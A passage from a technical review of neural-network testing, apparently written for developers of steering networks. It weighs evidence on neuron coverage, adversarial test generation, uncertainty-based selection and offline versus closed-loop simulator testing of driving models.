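| Surprise, by distance | levels of unfamiliarity | yes | number of buckets, upper bound | no | comparing each image with the training images |
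| Neuron paths | differences from typical decision paths | yes | number of groups, cut-off for relevance | only with angles sorted into classes | a backward calculation per image |
| NLC | joint spread of a layer's outputs | optional | none | yes | a covariance table per layer |

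## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Supporters of neuron coverage make three claims for it: a test set that covers more neurons might reveal more errors, reveal more varied errors, or produce a better network when a developer retrains on it. Each claim can hold without the others. A steering network may fail on a hundred frames of one shaded bend because of a single fault, while ten frames from ten different roads reveal fewer errors but more faults. A network retrained on the images it got wrong can steer correctly on all of them and still do no better on a new road.

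### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the first claim directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by raising coverage on eight networks and counting the errors. Six of the networks classified digits or small photographs. The other two, DAVE-orig and DAVE-norminit, were steering networks from DeepXplore.

They started from two standard adversarial attacks. One of these, projected gradient descent or PGD, looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that solves

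$$\max_{\delta}\; L(h(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $h$ is the network, $y$ is the correct output and $L$ measures the error, which for steering is the squared error of the angle. The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

To raise coverage, they added a term to both attacks that rewards an even spread of activity within a layer, so that neurons which are usually quiet start to respond. By varying the settings they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total. They then checked how neuron coverage, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, correlated with three qualities of a test set:

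- the share of images that fooled the network,
- how natural the images looked, according to two automatic scores,
- how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the possible answers.

For the last quality they used a measure from ecology, Pielou's evenness. If a share $p_i$ of the images ends up in class $i$ and there are $k$ classes, it is

$$J = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

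which is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when every image gets the same answer. A steering test set in which every image makes the car turn left would be the worst case.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 | 29 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 | 19 of 64 |
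| Balance of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 | 40 of 64 |

These counts combine the steering networks with the classifiers. But eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give exactly 64 combinations for errors found, and the two steering networks would account for 16 of them. Only two of the 64 results were strongly positive, so at least 14 of the 16 steering results did not support the claim.

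The table is slightly biased against coverage, because positive correlations had to be strong to be counted but negative ones did not. Most results fell in neither column.

The experiment also tests something narrower than the claim. The term added to the attack to spread activity makes each image activate many neurons, whereas a test set can also reach high coverage with ordinary images that each activate a few different ones. Unsurprisingly, an attack is worse at fooling the network when it must also spread activity, and the coverage term in DeepXplore likewise reduced the number of disagreements. Harel-Canada and colleagues appropriately limit their conclusion. They warn against using coverage as the goal of a search but don't call it useless.

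They list 82,669 neurons for each DAVE network, while Pei and colleagues list 1,560, and this difference affects the steering results. The larger number is exactly what a 100 by 100 pixel image gives if every position of every filter counts as a separate neuron. Coverage of "DAVE-2" is therefore a very different quantity in the two studies, although both use the same formula.

### Coverage-driven search against gradients and against chance

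*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared searches for coverage with searches that ignore it, on eight models and three datasets. Searching for coverage found adversarial examples, but effective adversarial examples often did not raise coverage. The coverage-based tools also needed larger changes to the inputs, which people could see.

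Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with more networks and a fourth dataset of satellite pictures. They compared two gradient attacks, PGD and a faster one-step method, with DeepHunter, a tool that applies random changes such as brightness, blur and rotation to an image and uses coverage to guide its next steps. The gradient attacks made the networks misclassify a significantly larger share of images than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001).

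This is strong evidence that gradients find errors efficiently, but weaker evidence against coverage, because the two kinds of search also differ in how they choose changes. PGD follows the gradient of the error, while DeepHunter tries changes at random. The result is most relevant to DeepTest, which also tries random changes of nearly the same kinds. DeepXplore combines the two approaches, following a gradient while also rewarding coverage.

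Yan and colleagues compare testing a network on images with large, visible changes to giving a program invalid input. That may be fair for digit recognition, but a steering network has to cope with rain and low sun, which visibly change the image. Finding a few errors caused by such conditions may therefore be more useful than finding many caused by faint noise.

It is fairer to compare coverage-guided search with a random search that makes the same kinds of change. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The coverage-guided searches returned a text to the queue for further changes if it raised coverage but did not lead the model to a wrong output.

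| Search | Texts that fooled the model, out of 10,000 | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 15 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 226 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 212 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 456 |

Two independent random runs of this size would typically differ by about 50 failures, so the gain of 15 from plain neuron coverage can't be distinguished from chance. The other gains are too large to be explained by chance. All three measures together found 29% more failures than random changes and took about four and a half minutes of extra computing.

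However, coverage may not explain the whole gain. The guided search returns some altered texts to the queue and changes them again, while the random baseline appears to alter only the original texts. A text with four altered words is more likely to cause an error than a text with one, regardless of which neurons it activates. The combined version keeps a text if any of the three measures rises, so it probably keeps the most texts and accumulates the most changes. A random search that kept the same number of altered texts would show how much of the gain is due to coverage.

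### Test-set size

Many reports of a link between coverage and errors compare test sets of different sizes. Suppose a steering network fails on 2% of road images. A random set of 100 images then reveals about 2 failures, and a random set of 1,000 reveals about 20. The larger set also covers more neurons, perhaps 55% instead of 40%. Across many such sets, coverage and failures would rise together almost perfectly, even though the images were chosen without regard to coverage and each was equally likely to reveal a failure whatever the size of its set.

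The remedy is to compare test sets of equal size. In ordinary software, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that code coverage was only weakly linked to a test suite's ability to find faults once they held the suite's size fixed. Harel-Canada and colleagues say their own result parallels this one. Yan and colleagues, writing in the same year as Harel-Canada, treat the benefit of code coverage as largely proven. Both views can be right, since developers who write tests to cover more lines usually end up with more tests, and more tests find more faults.

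Yan and colleagues give another reason why neural networks are a harder case for coverage than programs are. A test that runs a line of code for the first time exercises something separate and new. A network's behaviour, however, is continuous, and its meaning may lie in the pattern of all the activations together, so pushing one more neuron past a threshold does not necessarily produce new behaviour.

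### Adversarial images in the test set

Researchers usually support a new coverage criterion by showing that its score rises when they add adversarial images to the test set. Because those images reveal errors, higher coverage seems to go with more errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) disputes this interpretation. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared nearly everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images were sparse. The errors that earlier work credited to high coverage would then come from a search designed to find errors, which raised coverage as a by-product.

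Ren and colleagues tested this with a control that most earlier studies lacked. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it misclassified. They then added either the 5,000 correctly classified copies or the 5,000 misclassified ones to the originals and measured coverage again. If coverage responds to errors, the misclassified copies should raise it much more. The table shows results for the decoder-only models, which produce text one word at a time.

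| Measure | Gain from harmless copies (percentage points) | Gain from copies that fooled the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Averaged over all measures and model families in the study, harmless copies added about 4.6 points to coverage and harmful ones about 4.8, so roughly 95% of the gain came from adding altered texts of any kind. The paper gives the extra effect of errors as 0.32% in its summary and 0.28% in its results section, and its table works out to 0.23 points, but all three figures are tiny. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so coverage seems to respond slightly to errors. Still, a tester who sees boundary coverage jump by 22 points can infer almost nothing about whether the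 new tests contain failures.

The same control would work on a steering network. A tester could darken a few thousand frames and split them by whether the steering angle changed by more than a set margin. The tester would then take equal numbers from both groups and compare how much coverage each adds. Both groups should have the same average darkening, because heavier darkening can separately raise coverage and cause failures.

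The language-model figures don't apply to steering networks, because language models take separate words as input while a camera image varies smoothly, and none of the tasks resembles steering. The results may not hold for newer language models either, since the largest model tested has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. But the study does give a reason to distrust any steering result that reports higher coverage after adding failing images to a test set, without comparing them with a matched set of harmless images.

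### Choice of threshold

Coverage can't rank two test sets if both score close to 100%. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly full neuron coverage, and reports that unusual failures remain to be found after coverage reaches 100%. DeepXplore's digit networks fell well short of full coverage even with 10,000 images. Differences in the network, the scaling and the threshold can easily produce such a gap.

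Ren and colleagues' results show the effect of the threshold alone, because everything else stays the same. The figures are for 5,000 ordinary texts.

| Threshold | Coverage of BERT | Coverage of Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 37.1% |

At a threshold of 0.25, no further test could raise BERT's coverage score, even if it revealed errors, whereas new tests could still raise it at 0.75. A researcher who reports only one threshold can therefore make coverage look useless or informative for the same model, so a fair study has to report several, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did.

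A high threshold is also a problem for steering networks. With DeepXplore's scaling, most neurons in the largest layer of DAVE-orig may never reach 0.75 on any real road, so a low coverage score might reflect how the network is built more than gaps in the tests.

### More varied errors

The second claim has better support than the first, at least for variety of inputs. DeepXplore's diversity experiment measured little more than the size of a brightness change, but Ren and colleagues built test sets whose variety they knew in advance. The most varied set contained 5,000 different texts. A second set also had 5,000 texts, but they were a small sample and slightly altered copies of it. A third set was made the same way as the second but was larger. A good measure of variety should rank the different texts first, then the larger set of copies, then the smaller one.

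Coverage produced this order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. Ranking the three sets at random would produce it in about five or six. Size can't explain the result, because the most varied set was smaller than the second-ranked one. Most of the seven exceptions came from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where the scores had nearly reached their maximum, and from NLC, which Kim and colleagues criticize in their review for depending on the order of the tests.

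In a second experiment, the researchers varied the balance between classes by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The equivalent for steering would be to compare frames from straight roads with an equal number from a mix of straight roads and bends. A developer could use a measure that passed this test to detect that a large collection of road images contains mostly the same kind of driving. A histogram of the recorded steering angles might show this just as well and is easy to compute, so a study of steering should include that comparison.

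This seems to contradict Harel-Canada and colleagues, who found that raising coverage tends to make outputs less balanced. The results differ because Ren and colleagues used coverage to score image sets they had assembled without it, while Harel-Canada and colleagues used a search to raise the score. Some classes activate more neurons than others by default, so the search shifted towards those classes. A coverage score may therefore describe the variety of recorded drives reasonably well and still misdirect an automatic search.

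Varied inputs also do not guarantee varied errors. Frames of a forest, a bridge and a town are very different inputs, but the network may fail on all three because of low sun. Neither study grouped failures by cause, so the claim that coverage uncovers a wider range of faults remains largely untested.

### Retraining on high-coverage images

Developers usually repair failures by adding the images that caused them to the training data and retraining the network. If coverage measures the quality of a test set, retraining on images that raise coverage should improve the network more than retraining on other images.

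To test this, Yang and colleagues altered training images with DeepHunter, kept those that the network misclassified, and sorted them by whether they activated new neurons. They retrained one copy of each network on the images that did and another on the images that did not, then compared the copies on eleven measures, most of which describe how networks behave on adversarial images. None of the differences was statistically significant. The p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if there is no real difference, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

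This experiment isolates coverage better than the other retraining experiments because both groups consist of failures from the same tool. Its result does not rule out a small benefit, since two of the eleven p-values were 0.079, not far above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a test of this kind can miss a modest effect. A developer could reasonably conclude that any advantage is too small to justify a complicated selection procedure.

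The same researchers also retrained networks on a series of datasets, each of which contained the previous one and covered at least as many neurons. Quality rose and fell instead of improving steadily, and Yan and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier. If the added images were useful, they alone should have given the later networks an advantage, regardless of coverage.

A larger study by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks that classify digits or small photographs. They trained 25 networks on ordinary data, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each resulting set of adversarial images to get the other 75. One of their two estimates of each network's robustness, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's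 answer, so a higher score indicates a more robust network.

To compare coverage with robustness, they used Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of networks and ask whether the one with the higher coverage is also the more robust. If $C$ pairs agree in this way and $D$ pairs disagree, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Neuron coverage had correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness. This means the network with higher coverage was more robust in 36 to 42% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the other robustness measure.

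Dong and colleagues measured every network's coverage with the same ordinary test images, so the correlation compares different networks, not better and worse test sets. A network's coverage depends partly on how it is built, and duplicating a neuron, for example, can change it. Such differences could produce a weak correlation in either direction. Dong and colleagues also found that one family of networks often gave results opposite to the others.

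Their second comparison tests the claim more directly. For each retrained network, they measured how much the new adversarial images had raised coverage and how much robustness had improved. The two gains were unrelated for all but one criterion, where the correlation was negative. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because retraining can change all the weights and produce what is effectively a new network, whereas fixing a bug usually leaves the rest of a program unchanged.

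### Two kinds of failure that don't repair each other

One result of the retraining studies favours coverage-driven tools. Yan and colleagues found that training on PGD's images made a network more resistant to PGD but not to the images that coverage-driven tools produced. Training on the coverage-driven images protected only against the same kind of image. Yang and colleagues likewise found that their networks did significantly worse on DeepHunter's images after training on gradient attacks.

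Yan and colleagues' explanation was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while the gradient attacks they used cannot. To test this, Yang and colleagues built two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one that could only change brightness, contrast, noise and single pixel values, and another that could only shift, scale, shear, rotate and blur. If the explanation were right, gradient training should have helped more against the first version, but it did not. The two versions also found failures at similar rates.

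So the two kinds of search find different weaknesses, and a developer who uses only gradient attacks would leave some of them unfixed. But this doesn't show that coverage is responsible. Even the restricted DeepHunter can darken a whole image, while PGD changes each pixel separately in whichever direction most increases the network's error. A network that has learned to ignore faint noise won't necessarily cope with a dark image. DeepHunter might well find the same weaknesses with its coverage guidance switched off, but none of Yang and colleagues' comparisons included that version.

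Whether or not higher coverage finds more failures, a developer who retrains a steering network should test it again on every kind of image change, including those left out of the retraining, and on unaltered road images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, retraining on either kind of generated image made the networks significantly less accurate on unaltered images.

### Coverage as a list of what is untested

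The most defensible use of coverage is to find gaps in a test set, which is more modest than any of the three claims. A low score can reveal a gap even if a high score doesn't show that the set is complete. Just as programmers look for lines of code that no test has run, a developer of a steering network could list the neurons that no test image activates and look for training images that do activate them. If most of those images show tunnels, the test set probably needs images of tunnels.

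This only works when the training data contain such images. A programmer can usually read an unexecuted line of code and work out which input would reach it, but an inactive neuron has no readable meaning, and perhaps no realistic picture activates it. The developer can't tell that case from a real gap in the tests, so 100% coverage is a poor target.

In line with their results on variety, Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage could help developers choose a varied sample when they can label only part of a large collection. For steering networks, that might mean picking 1,000 frames from hours of unlabelled driving so that they don't all show the same motorway. The obvious comparison would be with frames taken at regular intervals or from different places on a map.

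### Uncertainty as a simpler rival

If the aim is to find errors among images that already exist, there is a simpler guide than the hidden neurons, namely how unsure the network is of its answer. A classifier gives a probability $p_i$ to each class, and one common score is

$$u = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The score is about 0.04 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.58 for probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The tester sorts the images by this score and labels the most uncertain first. The method needs no threshold, training data or access to the network's internals. Each image's score is also independent of the other images, while its contribution to coverage depends on which images came before it.

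A steering network like DAVE-2 outputs one angle and no probabilities, so a tester has to estimate its uncertainty another way. One way is to leave the dropout layers of a network such as DAVE-dropout switched on during testing and run the same image 20 times. Different neurons switch off in each run, and the spread of the 20 angles indicates how much the output depends on which neurons are off. Another way is to run several networks on the same image and measure how far apart their angles are. DeepXplore uses this disagreement to generate new images, but here the tester uses it to sort existing ones.

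Uncertainty is more directly related to errors than coverage is, because it concerns the network's output. It misses errors that the network makes confidently, for instance when every network has learned the same mistake from the same recordings. Selecting images by uncertainty also tends to produce clusters of similar images. If the network is uncertain about one frame of a shaded bend, it is also uncertain about the rest of the twenty frames recorded in that second, so a tester who labels the 100 most uncertain images may get images of only five bends.

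Coverage could still be useful here as a second step, to choose the uncertain images that activate different neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention selection by uncertainty as a separate line of work but did not compare it with coverage. A fair comparison on steering would give each method the same labelling budget, say 500 frames, and count the wrong angles it finds and the separate places on the road where they occur.

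## From a wrong angle on one image to a failure on the road

In offline testing, a tester counts wrong angles on fixed images, and no car moves. In closed-loop testing, the network drives a car in a simulator or on a track, so each angle it outputs changes the next image it receives. DeepXplore's guardrail picture and most of the other steering errors described so far come from offline tests. Whether such an error would take a car off the road depends on how large it is, how long it lasts and how the network responds to the images that follow.

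### Two degrees at 54 km/h

A simple model treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels don't slip. If the front wheel points away from the correct direction by an angle $\delta$, the car's heading drifts at a rate of $(v/L)\tan\delta$, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the wheelbase. For an error that lasts $\tau$ seconds and that nobody corrects, the car's distance from its proper line $T$ seconds after the error began is roughly

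$$y = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}\left(\tau T - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\right)$$

The table uses a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres. An error of 2 degrees at the front wheels is about 30 degrees at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15 to 1.

| Error at the front wheels | How long it lasts | Distance off line after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 2° to one side | 0.1 s | 0.28 m |
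| 2° to one side | 1 s | 1.5 m |
| 2°, changing sides every 0.1 s | 1 s | 0.15 m |
| 0.5° to one side | 1 s | 0.36 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The car stays well inside the lane after the error that lasts a tenth of a second, but leaves the lane after the one that lasts a full second. At 20 frames a second, an error on a single image lasts 0.05 seconds and moves the car about 14 centimetres.

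The second and third rows have the same mean absolute error, 2 degrees, and the same mean squared error, but the car ends up ten times as far off line when the error stays on one side. An average over separate images doesn't depend on their order, so it can be the same for harmless wobbling and a steady drift. Small errors also add up quickly if they are all in the same direction. The half-degree error in the last row puts the car 1.5 metres off line after two seconds and 3.3 metres after three.

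### What the next image does

These distances hold only if nothing corrects the error, but a driving network receives a new image many times a second. After the 0.1-second error, the car points about 1.1 degrees away from its lane, and the next image shows the road slightly turned. A network that has learned to recover from this position steers back. If it removes half of the remaining distance every second, the 0.28-metre offset shrinks to 0.14 metres after one second and 0.07 after two.

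Feedback can also limit the effect of a constant steering error. Suppose a network always steers half a degree too far to the right, but turns the front wheels back by one degree for every half metre the car is off line. The two effects cancel when the car is 0.25 metres to the right of its line, so it settles there instead of drifting out of its lane.

The new image may be unlike anything in the training data, so Nvidia trained DAVE-2 with added images showing the view from a drifting car. Without such images, the next angle may be worse than the last and lead to an even less familiar image. If the distance grows by half every second, 0.28 metres become 0.95 after three seconds, and the car leaves its lane because of an error that a better-trained network would have corrected.

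Failures of this kind often give some warning. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) monitored networks in a driving simulator by calculating which pixels most influenced the steering angle. In normal driving these were mostly along the edges of the lane, but before a failure many were in the background. The monitor's best configuration predicted 98% of the failures, some up to three seconds ahead.

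### Prediction error and driving quality

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks with lower offline errors drive better. They used 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns with traffic and pedestrians. The networks controlled only the steering, and an automated expert set the throttle and brake. Each evaluation had 25 trips to a destination, and the main score was the share of trips completed.

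The table shows how strongly several offline measures correlated with that share in a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training. Higher errors went with fewer completed trips, so the table leaves out the minus signs.

| Offline measure | Images used | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
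| Mean squared error | front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong class (left, straight or right) | front camera | 0.65 |
| Error above a set share of the correct angle | front camera | 0.64 |

With a correlation of 0.39, the usual score on the usual images explains only about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in driving quality. Two of the networks had the same mean squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

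Codevilla and colleagues calculated these correlations after discarding the half of the networks with the highest offline errors. Narrowing the range usually lowers a correlation, so offline error probably separates bad networks from good ones better than these figures suggest. The correlations in the table describe the harder problem a developer faces when choosing between several good networks.

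Changing the images helped more than changing the error formula. Side cameras show roughly the view from a car that has turned away from its lane, so their images test whether the network can recover. Adding up errors over several consecutive frames, weighted by speed, did not improve on the plain absolute error, although the vehicle model suggests that it should. This is probably because the recorded images still come from an expert's drive, so the sum estimates where the car would go if the network never reacted to its own drift.

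Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 more modern models on 36 longer routes in CARLA. These models plan a path and control the speed as well, and some of them use laser measurements in addition to the camera. The driving score was

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i$$

where $R_i$ is the share of route $i$ that the car completed and $P_i$ is a factor that falls with each collision or traffic offence. The two measures at the bottom of the table above now had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56, and the best of the existing measures reached about 0.61. The drop may come from the harder routes, the stricter score or the different models, since all of these changed at once.

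Their own measure gives more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain, which they estimate by running the model repeatedly with dropout on. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they used several separately trained models instead of dropout. The measure combines several errors with optimized weights, so part of the gain may come from fitting. On a small radio-controlled car driving long routes outdoors, the ordinary error in steering and speed was a better guide to the driving score than the weighted one. Still, the result suggests that disagreement between networks could help decide which offline errors matter most.

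### Ninety drives in a simulator

Correlations compare whole networks, but a tester wants to know whether an offline test would catch a particular failure. After a smaller comparison in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq and colleagues studied this with three networks from the Udacity competition (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda). They described a drive by 32 settings, such as the type of road, the weather and the car's speed, and generated 90 drives that together include every pair of values. They ran each drive two ways in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the offline test, the network received images from a drive that the simulator had steered correctly, and failed if its mean absolute error reached 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered, and failed if the car strayed more than about one metre from the middle of the lane.

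| Result of the 90 drives | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Failed only the offline test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed only the closed-loop test | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed on 46% of the drives for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. The offline test caught 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures, or 33%. In one drive it missed, the steering error on every image was below 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of small errors.

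A failed offline test was a much better sign of trouble, since 74 of the 76 offline failures were also closed-loop failures. This is partly because the car strayed too far in 83% of all drives. But 76 drives picked at random would have included about 13 harmless ones instead of two, so large average errors did carry some information.

The offline limit may be too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues set it at 2.5 degrees, the steering error they calculated would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That figure fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees away from its lane. If the front wheels are off by 2.5 degrees for that long, the car keeps turning and, according to the vehicle model above, moves about 4 metres sideways. An error of 0.6 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. A stricter limit would catch more of the missed failures but also produce more false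 alarms. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion that offline testing is too optimistic.

### A replication that looks just before the failure

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) object to how the original comparison measured offline errors. The correct angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which stayed in its lane and so received different images from a network drifting out of it. Averaging over the whole drive can also hide a run of large errors just before the car leaves the road. In a 30-second drive, an error of 10 degrees in the last second and a half and 0.5 degrees before that gives a mean of just under 1 degree, which passes the test.

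In their replication, Stocco and colleagues looked only at the images just before each failure. For each image, they used the recorded angle of the most similar-looking training image as the correct one. They did this in a simulator and with a small physical car. The offline and closed-loop results now largely agreed, with few missed failures and few false alarms. In most cases, they could see the errors build up before the car left the road.

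The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The replication shows that a car that leaves its lane has usually made a run of large steering errors first, and that a tester can measure those errors on images from the network's own drive if the tester knows where it failed. A tester who has only images recorded from a good driver, as in the Udacity data, lacks the images needed. The replication therefore supports analyzing a failed drive offline more than it supports replacing driving with offline testing.

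### What simulator-based testing measures and costs

In a closed-loop test, the tester can define a failure by what the car does, such as leaving its lane, hitting something, running a red light or failing to finish the route. The tester then doesn't need a correct angle for every image, which avoids most of the oracle problem, and two different but safe angles no longer cause a false alarm. The tester still has to choose limits, such as how far the car may stray.

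Simulator-based test generation searches for drives that make the car fail. It changes the shape of the road, the weather, other cars and pedestrians rather than pixels, and it may use the car's distance from the middle of the lane to choose the next test. Like neuron coverage, a guided search is worthwhile only if it works better than random testing. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) repeated a study in which a program that learned from earlier tests had found failures more effectively than random generation. In the replication, the learning program did no better than random generation.

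The main drawback is time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 30 minutes for one drive on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, and about 350 hours for just over 700 drives. DeepXplore found its first disagreement in half a second, and a program that kept finding them at that rate could produce 3,600 in half an hour. The 32 settings have more than four billion combinations, which is too many to try them all.

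Ul Haq and colleagues tried to reduce the testing effort by learning when an offline test is enough. They looked for rules that predict from the settings whether the two kinds of test will agree. The best rule for agreement was right only 71% of the time and applied only to Chauffeur on certain straight roads. The most reliable rule predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads and was right 95% of the time. The rules also differed between networks, so a developer could not reuse one network's rules for another.

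### Does a simulated failure happen on a real road?

One objection is that a simulator only approximates real driving. Its images look cleaner than a camera's, and it may leave out the delay before the wheels turn, the grip of the tyres or a bump in the road. A network may fail in simulation because the picture looks artificial, or pass because the simulator left out something that would make it fail on the road.

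Ul Haq and colleagues checked the images by matching 92 simulated drives with stretches of the Udacity recordings that had similar steering angles. On average, the networks' errors on the simulated and real images differed by 0.6 degrees for Komanda, 0.7 for Autumn and 2 for Chauffeur. For Chauffeur, the difference was more than 2.5 degrees in a third of the pairs, and in all of those pairs the error was larger on the simulated images. The matched images could still look quite different because the researchers had matched only the steering angles. When Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to make the simulated and real images look alike, the errors became statistically indistinguishable in many cases.

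However, similar errors on images don't guarantee similar driving. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) copied a real test track in a simulator and compared a simulated car with a 1:16-scale physical one. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each. On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track were not, and the physical car drove less smoothly, with more frequent corrections. As in the example of the 2-degree errors, a distribution of angles doesn't show the order in which they occurred.

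They then disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, or with an adversarial pattern calculated from the network's weights. Each of the 321 set-ups ran for one lap in the simulator and one on the track, 642 laps in total. They scored the severity of each failure by how early in the lap the car left the track and whether it got back on.

| Disturbance | Same severity in both | Worse in the simulator | Worse on the physical track |
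|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, fog, noise and similar effects | 165 | 44 | 76 |
| Adversarial pattern | 20 | 16 | 0 |

The results carried over in 58% of the set-ups. With the ordinary effects, the car left the track for good on 53% of the simulated laps and 67% of the physical ones, so the simulator underestimated failures. It overestimated them with the adversarial pattern, where Chauffeur failed on eight of twelve simulated laps and none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that variation in real camera images makes a precisely calculated pattern less effective. If so, the disagreements that DeepXplore finds by filling a rectangle with a calculated pattern may carry over less well than those it finds by changing the brightness.

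In 86 set-ups, the simulated car completed its lap without a failure, but 25 of these (29%) failed on the physical track. The network's uncertainty in the simulator helped to find them, because 21 of the 25 were among the 42 set-ups with above-median uncertainty. A tester who ran only those 42 would skip about half of the physical tests and miss four failures. Stocco and colleagues report this as 5% missed failures, but they divide by all 86 set-ups, and the four are 16% of the 25 failures.

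These numbers come from a toy-sized car that drove at up to 5 km/h on an 11-metre track without traffic. Even on the physical track, software added the fog and blur to the camera images. The study therefore measures how the camera and the mechanics affect the result, but not the further difference between artificial and real fog. These effects could be larger or smaller for a full-sized car on a public road.

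Two simulators can also disagree. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) moved tests of a pedestrian-detection system from one industrial simulator to another and, according to Stocco and colleagues, found low agreement between the two simulators. In lecture slides, Stocco (2026) presents an approach that generates tests in two simulators, runs each test in both and combines the results. This is differential testing applied to simulators instead of networks, so it misses whatever both simulators leave out.

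### What an offline disagreement is good for

An offline disagreement takes little effort to find and is best used as a suggestion for a driving test. It shows that at least one network is probably sensitive to a specific change in a scene. It doesn't show that a car would crash. Ul Haq and colleagues' 74 out of 76 doesn't show that either, because those were large errors averaged over whole drives, not errors on one image.

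A tester can sort the suggestions before running a simulator by checking how long each error lasts. If darkening one frame makes a network steer the wrong way, the tester can darken the following frames by the same amount and count how many in a row give an error in the same direction. The vehicle model shows how many are needed. The time it takes to move a distance $d$ sideways is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2dL}{v^2\tan\delta}}$$

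At 15 m/s, a steering error of 2 degrees has to last about 0.76 seconds, or 15 frames at 20 frames a second, to use up a margin of 0.85 metres. An error of 0.5 degrees has to last 1.5 seconds, or 31 frames. At twice the speed, each error has to last only half as long. Checking how long an error lasts gives more weight to changes that persist on a real road, such as dirt on the lens or a dark sky, than to patterns that cause an error on only one frame. This is still an offline test, so it can't show whether the network would recover.

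The errors that last long enough are worth running in a simulator, with the same change applied to every image and each network driving separately. This also helps to show which of the networks was wrong, which can't be determined from the disagreement alone.

Finding no disagreements between networks is weak evidence that a network drives safely. Ul Haq and colleagues' offline test missed two thirds of the closed-loop failures even though it checked predictions against the correct steering angles. A tester who can only compare networks with each other can also miss errors that the networks share.

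## Use before a driving system is released

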